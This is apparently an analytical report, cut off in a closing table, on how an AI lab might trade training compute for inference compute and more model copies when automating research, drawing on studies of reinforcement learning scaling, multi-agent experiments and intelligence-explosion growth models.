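A second comparison gives some support for the rough size of the effect. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, which gives a c of 1 in tokens and 0.5 with the square-root adjustment. But the analysis counts only the tokens that models write, not the many they have to read on this test.

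The gpt-oss pair avoids the problem of dates, since OpenAI released both models on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort and measured how much each model gained per additional token. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. The smaller model also started from a lower score, so c for replacing the larger model must be high on this benchmark. Tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools while helping a customer, looks more favourable because the smaller model gained more per token, although the larger model still scored higher at every budget. Each gain per token was calculated from only two effort levels.

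### Reinforcement learning has its own exchange rate

Training compute now includes a growing amount of reinforcement learning, which doesn't seem to exchange for inference at the same rate as pre-training does. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published of the scores of o1, its first reasoning model, on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so ten times the reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times the inference, and c is about 0.5.

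Ord checked this rule against later models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But Ord infers that increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for the rule.

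A low c here means that inference easily replaces reinforcement learning, but whether a laboratory should therefore do little reinforcement learning depends on how much it already does. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, and a developer increases it to 10%. Total training compute rises by only 9%, yet the model needs a third as many tokens. Measured against total training compute, c is about 13, an extremely good return on training. If reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same saving, and c drops to about 0.65. An exchange rate measured when reinforcement learning used little compute is therefore of little use for estimating the rate for a developer that now devotes half its training compute to it.

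Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already solve, more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. But it doubts the exact rate, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on company charts and better methods can change them. In one smaller-scale comparison, one reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

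Reinforcement learning also extends the range over which inference is useful. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord separates this effect from the gain at a fixed length of reasoning, for an early reasoning model on hard mathematics problems. At a fixed length, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points. Teaching the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long added 28 more. Giving the original model 30 times as many tokens wouldn't necessarily add those 28 points. A measurement of c should therefore use models that have all learned to reason at length. Otherwise, the measurement will combine the value of extra tokens with the value of learning to use them.

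### Why the trade fails at both ends

Equal-performance curves are usually L-shaped, so training and inference compute can usefully replace each other only near the bend. With little training and a lot of inference, the weaker model reaches a point where more inference compute stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in every release period he examined. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens didn't get the best score, although the number of tokens that models could use productively generally grew over time. *Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives saturation points for both parallel attempts and successive revisions, so switching from one to the other doesn't remove the limit.

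More training can replace inference only up to a point, because a model must make at least one attempt or search at least one position. Training alone may also be unable to reach a given score. In Villalobos and Atkinson's analysis of Hex, larger training runs without more search stopped improving play at about 500 rating points below perfection. Near perfect play, only one combination of training and inference was efficient, so neither could be traded for the other.

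The S-shape of most performance curves explains much of this. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the straight lines in many charts of score against compute are the middle of an S, where most of the gains occur. Suppose that in this middle part, ten times the training compute and ten times the inference compute each add 20 points, so c is 1. Near the top of the weaker model's curve, ten times the inference compute might add only 2 points. If ten times the training compute still adds 20, c rises to 10. Using an exchange rate from the middle of the curve would greatly overstate the benefit of extra inference near the top.

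Inference compute can replace less training compute on harder tasks. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that scores rose quickly with inference compute and then levelled off, below 10¹⁶ FLOP on easy mathematics tests and at considerably higher compute on harder ones. Models could therefore benefit from more thinking on the harder tests, but no amount of it solved problems beyond their ability. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model of generating answers and picking the best one. In that model, extra inference beats extra training if the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

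In Ruiloba Portilla's data, extra inference was least able to make up for less training on the harder tests, where the larger gpt-oss model gained more per token than the smaller one. He nevertheless concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, and Ord expects inference to help most on tasks that take people a long time and call for methodical thought.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "hard" for two kinds of problem, both of which occur in research. A long calculation may be hard because it has many steps, but if the weaker model can do each one, more tokens let it finish. When a problem needs an idea the model almost never produces, more tokens mostly produce more failures. Snell and colleagues found that a small model could overtake a larger one on problems where the small model already had some success. Before relying on any published value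 of c, a laboratory can therefore test whether the weaker model ever succeeds on a sample of the laboratory's real tasks.

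## Estimating what each additional copy adds

The exchange rate c covers a single task. On a longer project, the laboratory also needs to know how much additional copies speed up the research. If the work consists of thousands of separate analyses, twice as many copies finish about twice as many analyses in the same time. The gain is usually smaller on a single problem whose parts depend on each other.

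Copies duplicate each other's work. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second robot is as useful as the first, but a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

Some steps also have to happen in sequence. No copy can interpret an experiment before it ends, and adding more copies does not shorten the wait.

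Copies spend part of their work on coordination, because they have to divide the problem, read each other's results and combine them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that the total number of reasoning turns in a group grew as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Their fit predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one.

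Finally, copies with identical parameters tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have, but he doesn't measure how similar the errors of AI copies are. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the average of n copies' estimates is only as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, averaging a hundred copies is as accurate as averaging about nine independent ones, and adding more copies can never match more than ten. Shared errors do less damage when a reliable checker picks the best attempt. If the attempts' scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.1 between them reduces the gain from picking the best by only about 5%. Mixing different models can also reduce shared errors.

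### The copies exponent

The copies exponent, p, combines these effects in one number. Multiplying the number of copies by n multiplies the pace of research by n to the power p. If p is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the pace, and if p is 0, extra copies don't change it.

| p | Pace with 2 times the copies | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
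| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16 |

One more copy adds p times the average contribution of the existing copies, where p is the exponent. In a group of 100 copies with p = 0.3, the average copy accounts for 1% of the pace, and the next copy adds about 0.3%.

The middle value comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden model research on AI software after AI has taken over all of it. Their equation for the pace, at a given level of software, is:

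pace ∝ (thinking^α × experiments^(1−α))^λ

Here α is the share of progress due to thinking rather than to compute for experiments, and λ represents the diminishing returns to working in parallel. If the laboratory adds copies without adding experiments, p = λ × α. Davidson and Houlden use λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so p = 0.3, and they vary p from 0.15 to 0.6.

Neither input has been measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for the whole economy and warns that diminishing returns to parallel work are hard to separate from ideas becoming harder to find. Some evidence for α comes from interviews cited by Davidson and Houlden, in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That answer implies an exponent of about 0.22 on experiments. In the equation above, that exponent is λ × (1 − α), so with λ = 0.6, α is about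 0.63 and p about 0.38. The researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced, so their answers support the range better than any value within it.

Separating λ from α helps when applying p outside AI research. Pure mathematics needs few experiments, so α should be close to 1 and p close to 0.6. In a field where laboratory experiments account for four fifths of progress, p would be 0.12. Both figures assume that λ is 0.6 in every field, which nobody has shown.

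The gain from extra copies also depends on whether experiments grow with them. The laboratory's running-heavy plan has 32 times as many copies as its training-heavy plan. With the same number of experiments, that would multiply the pace by 2.8, before allowing for the copies being weaker. With 32 times as many experiments as well, it would multiply the pace by 32 to the power 0.6, or about 8.

### Faster copies or more copies

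Davidson and Houlden work through an example in which AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they give about 15 times the pace. (The paper prints the first exponent as α to the power λ, but the result of 2.8 comes from α × λ.)

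Speed does better in this calculation because the penalty for parallel work doesn't apply to it. A fast copy sees the result of each step before it takes the next, so it doesn't duplicate its own work. The equation above applies λ to all research input, so there faster thinking also gives only 2.8 times the pace, and the two changes together give 7.7 times. The worked example seems closer to how research proceeds, but only if the copies spend most of their time thinking, since faster thinking doesn't shorten a six-hour experiment.

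This matters for small models, which can often generate text faster than large ones. The laboratory's weaker model needs 3.2 times less compute per token. If the laboratory uses the whole saving to run more copies, it can run 32 times as many at the same speed, which gives 2.8 times the pace. If it instead runs ten times as many copies, each 3.2 times as fast, it generates the same number of tokens, but the worked example's exponents give 10^0.3 × 3.2^0.5, or about 3.5 times the pace.

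Running copies faster usually means running fewer of them, because chips process fewer requests at once when each has to finish quickly. With these exponents, doubling the speed is worthwhile only if the laboratory can keep at least 32% of its copies. The gain also shrinks if reading from memory limits the speed.

### Why the exponent can't stay constant

If p is constant, enough copies can produce any pace. At p = 0.3, each tenfold increase in pace takes about 2,150 times as many copies. Growth models commonly assume a constant p, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does.

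Trammell objects that it can't hold without limit. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and then more engineers would help.

He calls such tools parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. In his model, the scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits the effective amount of research.

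Serial steps alone can make the exponent p fall as copies are added. Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, including ten days of steps that must be done in sequence, and the other 90 days of work can be divided evenly among any number of copies. Ten copies would finish in 19 days, a hundred in 10.9, and a thousand in just over 10. The value of p is 0.72 for the first tenfold increase in copies, 0.24 for the second and 0.03 for the third. A value measured with ten copies would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of using a thousand.

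*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with a more gradual version of the argument. A growing group of researchers takes the easily divided tasks first, so the tasks left for later arrivals are harder to divide.

Trammell's main interest is in what happens when AI improves AI. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

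- If it improves at least as fast as the effective supply of researchers, the usual models still apply, and progress can accelerate as they predict.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

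These cases describe growth over a long period. A laboratory planning one year of work has mostly fixed tools, so it needs to know whether the limit these tools impose is closer to 50 copies or 50,000.

The limit could be much higher for AI than for people. New copies can start with the same parameters and context instead of needing years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several agents each controlled a robot and worked on the same training problem, copying and merging each other's successful methods through Git. Larger groups of agent-robot pairs found a good method much sooner. However, each new agent also brought a robot, so the capacity to run experiments grew along with the number of copies.

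Trammell accepts that easy sharing could produce a large one-time jump but notes that it doesn't remove the limit. Reading also uses tokens. Suppose every copy in the laboratory writes one report of 1,000 tokens a day and reads all the others. With 1,700 copies, the reading takes 1.7 million of each copy's 4 million daily tokens. With 55,000 copies, it would take 55 million, nearly 14 times the daily allowance. A large group therefore has to choose what its members read, which brings back some of the duplication.

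### Experiments with different numbers of agents

Only some published experiments measure anything like p, because that requires giving each extra agent its own inference compute. Others divide a fixed total among more agents, which tests whether several short efforts are better than one long one.

*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent its own chip. Its developers tested it on 30 machine-learning competitions, and the agents built on a shared pool of solutions. The scores below are average percentiles on the leaderboards of human competitors.

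| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Interpolating between these scores suggests that four agents needed about 8 hours to reach the level that one agent reached in 72. Four times as many agents were therefore nine times as fast, so p is about 1.6. A value above 1 is possible because a single agent can get stuck on one line of solutions, while a group can explore several. Doubling from four agents to eight helped much less, with p about 0.5 at a score of 63.5 and 0.15 at 71.2. The scores have standard errors of about 3.5 points, so neither value of p is clearly above zero. Since every agent also added a chip for experiments, these figures are closer to λ than to p.

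Sharing was essential to the gain. Eight agents that worked separately reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, barely above the single agent.

The developers also fitted a formula for the score as a function of agents and time. It suggests that a doubled budget should go partly to running about 1.4 times as many agents and partly to running them for longer. The formula fits closely overall, but at 24 hours it predicts a gain of about 4 points from going from four agents to eight, while the measured gain was 0.6. Using it for larger groups is therefore risky.

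In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and formal mathematical proofs. A 27-billion-parameter model worked on each task for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. Twenty independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement of about a hundred. Diminishing returns like these are expected from independent attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it.

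Sharing a forum helped small teams of agents. On one machine-learning task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The forum posts suggest that large teams do worse because agents quickly adopt each other's solutions. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas, but it can also leave a large team pursuing a single idea. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs per size. Part of the drop may also be due to the forum's design, because its index showed members of the largest teams only new and unread posts.

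*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four at the same total cost. Using four independent agents improved results on three tasks by 10% to 21% but made no difference on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. That task resembles an experiment Trammell proposes, in which growing groups of agents try to train such a model more efficiently within a fixed time.

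All of Tan and colleagues' arrangements levelled off, partly because the agents accumulated long records of past attempts. As these records grew, each agent's changes to the code shrank from about 100 lines to a few. In a test on one programming contest, four agents that had stalled gained another 1.9% by continuing. When the researchers erased everything except the best solution and restarted the agents, they gained 7.0% at about half the cost. A plateau can therefore come from how the agents work rather than how many there are, and removing it is a small example of better parallelization technology.

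Another approach is to divide up the research directions in advance. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working on a similar training task formed separate teams for the model's design, its training schedule and its optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters). Their seven improvements came from several directions.

Kim and colleagues also held total compute fixed, in 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, the best arrangement scored 81% higher than a single agent, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, groups did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The average effect across all tasks was about zero. In further tests with one to nine agents, one of Google's models did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with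 fewer.

The most reliable finding from these trials is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The results are weaker evidence about long research projects. The trials averaged only 4,800 tokens, divided among the agents, so each agent had little left for its own work after reading messages. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks was open-ended research.

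### Measuring p and spotting saturation

A laboratory can measure p on its own work with a modest experiment:

1. Choose a problem typical of the real work, with a reliable score and a fixed starting point.
2. Run groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies, each several times. Keep the model and the tokens per copy per hour the same.
3. Hold the total compute for experiments fixed to measure p. If it will grow with the copies in the real project, let it grow in the test too.
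4. Record how long each group takes to reach several target scores.
5. Calculate p for each doubling separately: p = log(old time ÷ new time) ÷ log 2.

Suppose four copies take 40 hours to reach the target, eight take 32 and sixteen take 30. The first doubling gives p = 0.32 and the second gives 0.09. The group is close to saturation at eight copies, but an average over both doublings would hide this.

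The time each group takes to reach a given score is a better measure than its final score. Near the top of a scale, all groups look alike because little improvement is left, even if the larger ones got there much sooner. Trammell makes the related point that an experiment has to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. Comparing the groups at the same score does this.

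If the copies work independently, the laboratory can estimate results for different group sizes from one set of runs. Wang and colleagues ran about 100 agents per task and averaged the best score from every possible subset of a given size. For example, five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 give an expected best of 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. The same method works for times if the laboratory averages the shortest time from each subset. The estimate becomes unreliable as the subset approaches the size of the whole pool. The method doesn't work for copies that communicate, so the laboratory has to run those as real groups.

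Logs can show saturation before the scores do. Signs include a rising share of experiments that repeat earlier ones and a rising share of turns that produce nothing new. In Tan and colleagues' single-agent runs on a chip-programming task, 532 of 763 turns produced no candidate solution, and those turns used two thirds of the money. ENPIRE also tracks how much of the time its robots and chips are busy. If the equipment is always busy and copies are waiting for it, more copies will only lengthen the queue. If it stands idle while the copies work out what to try, more or faster copies may help.

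## Estimating how many weaker researchers equal one stronger one

The running-heavy plan has 32 times as many copies as the training-heavy plan. If the copies in both plans were equally good, this would make research 2.8 times as fast at p = 0.3. But the copies in the running-heavy plan come from a model with a tenth of the training compute. The laboratory therefore needs to know whether using the better model, with the same number of copies, would speed up research by more than a factor of 2.8.

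### Converting quality into copies

Suppose that replacing every weak researcher in a team with a strong one multiplies the pace by m. Keeping the weak researchers and multiplying their number by k would multiply the pace by k^p. The two changes are equally good when k^p = m, which gives:

k = m^(1/p)

If the strong researchers double the pace and p is 0.3, the team would need about ten times as many weak ones to match that pace.

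| Pace with strong researchers (m) | Equivalent number of weak ones, p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.2 times | 190 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 4 times | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 times | 4.6 million | 2,200 | 46 |

When p is small, modest changes in m or p change k enormously. A claim that one researcher equals a thousand others may therefore reflect a strong belief about quality or just a low value of p.

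The values m and k are easy to confuse. Someone who says a brilliant chemist is worth 25 ordinary ones is giving a value of k. A team of such chemists would then work 25^0.3 ≈ 2.6 times as fast as an ordinary team of the same size. Using 25 as m would make each brilliant chemist worth about 46,000 ordinary ones.

The quality exponent, q, links m to training compute. If the number and speed of copies stay fixed, multiplying training compute by R multiplies the pace by R^q. The equivalent number of weaker copies is then R^(q/p). If q/p is 2, multiplying training compute by ten raises the pace as much as running a hundred times as many copies.

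### Evidence from human scientists

People also differ in research ability, and scientists' output is very uneven. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many contributions each author had made in an index of chemistry papers and a history of physics. The number of authors with n contributions was roughly 1/n² of the number with one, so for every 100 authors with one contribution, about 25 had two and about one had ten.

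In 1957 the physicist William Shockley found a similar pattern within individual research laboratories, where the logarithm of a person's output roughly followed a bell curve. He suggested that publishing a paper depends on several abilities that multiply together, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such steps would produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). If AI research works the same way, a model that is slightly better at every step could be much better overall. A team could reduce that advantage by checking the work between steps, so that one copy's error doesn't ruin the final result.

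Publication counts measure credit, which can be much more uneven than contribution. The head of a group often appears as an author on work that others did. Early success brings money, equipment and good students, which lead to more papers. And if ten equally able groups race to solve a problem, the winner may get nearly all the credit even if the runner-up would have finished a month later, so that the winner advanced the field by only a month.

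Studies of scientists who die or leave come closer to measuring contribution, because they show what happens without the person. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Fabian Waldinger studied German physics, chemistry and mathematics departments after the Nazi government dismissed many of their members, and found no loss of productivity among the colleagues who stayed, even where the dismissed scientists were outstanding.

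A later study by Azoulay and others, covering 452 deaths, found that after a star died, scientists who had not worked with the star published about 8% more in the star's field, and that these papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Some of a star's contribution may therefore be work that others would have done if the star had not dominated the field.

None of these studies gives a value of m. They measure how losing one person affects others, and they leave out most of the star's own work. A laboratory that switches to a better model improves all its researchers at once, which has no close parallel in human science. The human evidence suggests that quality matters a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the gain is twofold or fourfold.

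### Estimates for AI researchers

Forethought's model of AI research counts every improvement in AI software as an equivalent increase in copies. Forethought therefore needed a value for q/p, the number of doublings of copies that would be as useful as one doubling of effective training compute (training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods). Toy machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Forethought gave more weight to the experiments and chose 2.

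Both figures include an adjustment, which a footnote explains. The original estimates were 1.2 and 2.0, and they measured the gain in output per unit of inference compute. Under the square-root rule, a model with twice the training compute needs about 1.4 times as much compute to run, which is half a doubling, and the original estimates already subtract that half. Forethought added it back because better training methods can improve a model without making it larger. The adjusted figures are therefore right for comparing equal numbers of copies. A laboratory that only increases training compute also gets a larger model, so 1.2 and 2.0 are the right figures when its inference budget is fixed.

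The underlying 1.2 is close to the exchange rate of 1.18 in the Hex experiments, which is the same kind of measure. In Hex, however, the extra inference went into a longer search for one move. Extra researchers on a project duplicate work and wait for each other, so an exchange rate from single tasks may understate how many weaker researchers it takes to replace a stronger one.

Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, later calculated that his assumptions imply research goes about 4 times as fast with ten times the effective training compute. This is the same estimate in different units, since q = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and 10^0.6 is about 4.

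He then tried a calculation based on a survey for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Researchers at AI companies had estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as the best. The estimate was 2.5 times as fast as with the company's actual mix of staff, and 6.25 times as fast as with only median researchers. The comparison with median researchers fits AI better, because copies of one model are all equally good and a new model improves all of them.

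To turn 6.25 into a value of q, Davidson needed to know how much training compute separates a median expert from a top one. He used guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and the Forethought paper gives enough detail to reconstruct the steps:

1. Greenblatt guesses that a million times the effective compute improves an AI's rank within a profession by a factor of 100 million. That is eight factors of ten in rank for six in compute.
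2. The paper assumes that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, which is three factors of ten in rank below the top.
3. Three factors of ten in rank therefore take 3 × 6/8 = 2.25 factors of ten in compute.
4. If 2.25 factors of ten make research 6.25 times as fast, one makes it 6.25^(1/2.25), or about 2.3, times as fast.

Davidson's own result was 2.2, so q is about 0.34. The table compares the estimates at p = 0.3.

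| Basis of the estimate | Pace with ten times the effective training compute | Equivalent number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Toy machine-learning experiments | 3.2 times | 50 times |
| Human productivity studies | 5.6 times | 320 times |
| Forethought's chosen value | 4 times | 100 times |
| Survey of AI company researchers | 2.2 times | 14 times |

If the plan that spends more compute on inference runs 32 times as many copies, the weaker model is the better choice under the survey estimate, but the stronger model is better under the other three estimates.

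The first three rows start from equivalent numbers of copies, so they favour the stronger model whatever p is. The survey row starts from pace, so its result depends on p. If p is 0.6, ten times the training compute is worth only 3.7 times the copies, but if p is below about 0.23, the survey estimate also favours the stronger model.

The 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt's guess assumes that only part of the extra compute goes into making the AI smarter. The rest goes into running a thousand times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast. With the exponents from Forethought's worked example (0.3 for the number of copies and 0.5 for speed), the added copies and speed would make research about 16 times as fast, or 1.6 times for each factor of ten in compute. If the developer could spend that compute on quality instead and get the same speedup, the 2.2 would rise to about 3.5. That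 would close most of the gap with the 4-fold estimate, though both would still rest largely on guesses.

Davidson originally got 1.5 because he used the survey's 2.5 where he needed 6.25. He remarked that this result made doubling effective training compute worse than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong to him. He later corrected the figure to 2.2 but left in the remark, which no longer holds. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of copies makes research 1.23 times as fast, while doubling training compute makes it 1.13 times as fast with the old figure and 1.27 times with the new one.

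The margin is small, however, and the remark is true if p is above about 0.34. It is also true at p = 0.3 if the laboratory gets the improvement by training a larger model and keeps its inference compute fixed. The laboratory can then run only 71% as many copies, which cuts the gain from 1.27 to 1.14.

### Research taste

Using a single value of q assumes that research ability is one skill. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In that model, coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

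Extra copies can write more code, but they help less once compute limits the number of experiments. Better taste still helps then. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and the weak model's ideas work 2% of the time while the strong model's work 6% of the time. The laboratory gets two successes a month with the weak model and six with the strong one. Ten times as many weak copies would propose ten times as many ideas, but the laboratory could still test only 100 of them. The extra copies would help only if they could predict which ideas were likely to work, which is a form of taste.

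In this example, m is 3 and p is close to zero, so no number of weak copies is enough. If experiments took almost no compute, the laboratory could test every idea, and three times as many weak copies would match the strong ones.

AI 2027's forecasts show how much could depend on taste. Forethought reports that they give a 5-fold speed-up from a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best humans at coding but lags behind them in taste, and a 417-fold speed-up from an AI that matches the best human researchers at everything. If the two systems are equally fast and numerous, the difference in quality is worth a factor of 83. Making up that difference with more copies of the weaker system would take about 2.5 million times as many at p = 0.3. These are forecasts about systems that did not exist at the time, and Forethought uses a much lower range of 2 to 32 for its less capable automated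 researcher.

### Can enough average researchers replace the best one?

One view is that no number of average researchers can replace an exceptional one. A thousand chimpanzees working together at high speed could not do a physicist's work, and the gap between two AI models might be large enough for the same to be true of them. An AI that had understood everything on the internet might also easily make many discoveries that nobody else could, because it would approach problems in a way no one had tried. Data on how much human researchers achieve together would then be of little use for estimating how many weaker AIs equal that one.

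Davidson accepts much of this. He agrees that no number of average people could match a super-genius, and treats the equivalent number of copies as a unit of measurement. In his illustration, raising researchers' productivity by one standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, the same effect as tripling their number. He assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed by another 1.5. After nearly six, progress is ten times as fast, which by this calculation is equivalent to having about 500 times as many researchers, although 500 times as many average people might never achieve it.

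This conversion works for predicting the pace of a better AI, provided each further improvement in quality helps as much as the last, but it is misleading for a laboratory choosing between real copies. Multiplying the number of real copies by 100 may not match a tenfold increase in training compute, because p is likely to fall long before the laboratory has that many. If p falls, k rises, so the conversion understates how many copies the laboratory would need.

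Davidson also suggests a way to check whether quality becomes more valuable near the top. If replacing the tenth-best researcher with the best would speed up progress as much as replacing a median researcher with the best, most of the benefit comes at the top. He guesses that this comparison would raise his estimate, but nobody appears to have made it.

The opposite view is that enough adequate researchers can substitute for better ones. Another survey that Forethought cites offers some support. Five researchers considered the scenario from Forethought's worked example, with 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast. Their guesses of the effect on AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. The AIs in this scenario are no better than the people they replace, so the whole gain comes from numbers and speed. The mean estimate is larger than the 2.5-fold gain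 estimated in the AI 2027 survey for making all of a company's staff as good as its best researchers. But it requires 900 times as much thinking, and much of the benefit comes from speed, which a laboratory can't get just by adding copies.

The sources disagree on how many average researchers equal the best one. Forethought expects the best human researcher to equal "much more than 30" average ones. With the 2.5-fold survey figure and Forethought's p of 0.3, a team of top researchers would match a team only 21 times its size drawn from the company's usual mix. Lowering p to 0.15 raises the ratio to 450. The single best researcher may also be well above the survey's "top" group.

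### When other tasks limit the gain

Another argument is that greater intelligence adds little once other parts of research limit progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones who ran the Hex experiments) models research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Overall progress is a kind of average of progress on each task, and a parameter θ determines how much the slowest tasks lower that average.

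Jones's main examples use θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, their harmonic mean is 1. If the output of one becomes infinite, the mean rises only to 2.

If θ = −1 and machines account for a third of research spending, making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do speeds up research by a factor of 2.25. If AI does only half of those tasks and equipment such as microscopes does the rest, the factor is 1.44.

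Automating more of the tasks that people now do raises the limit on how fast progress can be. If infinitely productive machines do 25% of those tasks, progress becomes at most 4 times as fast. If they do 90%, the limit rises to 225 times. A tenfold acceleration requires automating about half of the tasks, however intelligent the AI is.

This limits the benefit of extra copies as much as that of extra intelligence. On the tasks machines can do, doubling a machine's productivity has the same effect in the model as halving its cost. Halving the cost buys twice as many machines for the same money, so the model values a strong researcher no more than several weak ones with the same total output. In this respect it is more favourable to large numbers than the copies exponent is, because it has no separate penalty for working in parallel.

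A stronger model has a separate advantage if it can do tasks that the weaker one can't. Suppose the weak model can take over 25% of the human tasks and the strong one 90%. No number of weak copies can then make progress more than 4 times as fast. In Jones's example where machines start out doing half of all tasks, the strong system reaches that speed once machines are on average 2.1 times as productive as they were at the start. A laboratory should therefore find out which tasks each model can do before it compares their speeds.

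Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in 2019 from the make-up of research teams in hundreds of fields. They found it was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. Those estimates come from differences between people, so applying them to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that machines have become vastly better than people at some tasks without a matching rise in overall progress. For example, a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

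The limits are much weaker in fields where nearly all the work is thinking. Jones suggests that extreme intelligence might speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, but much less in drug development and particle physics. Research on battery materials is probably closer to drug development, so a battery laboratory may gain less than a mathematics group from either a better model or more copies.

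### The slow-corporation argument

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much progress an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. They argue that if the loss would be large, the gain from faster, more numerous and better researchers should be large too. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

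| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
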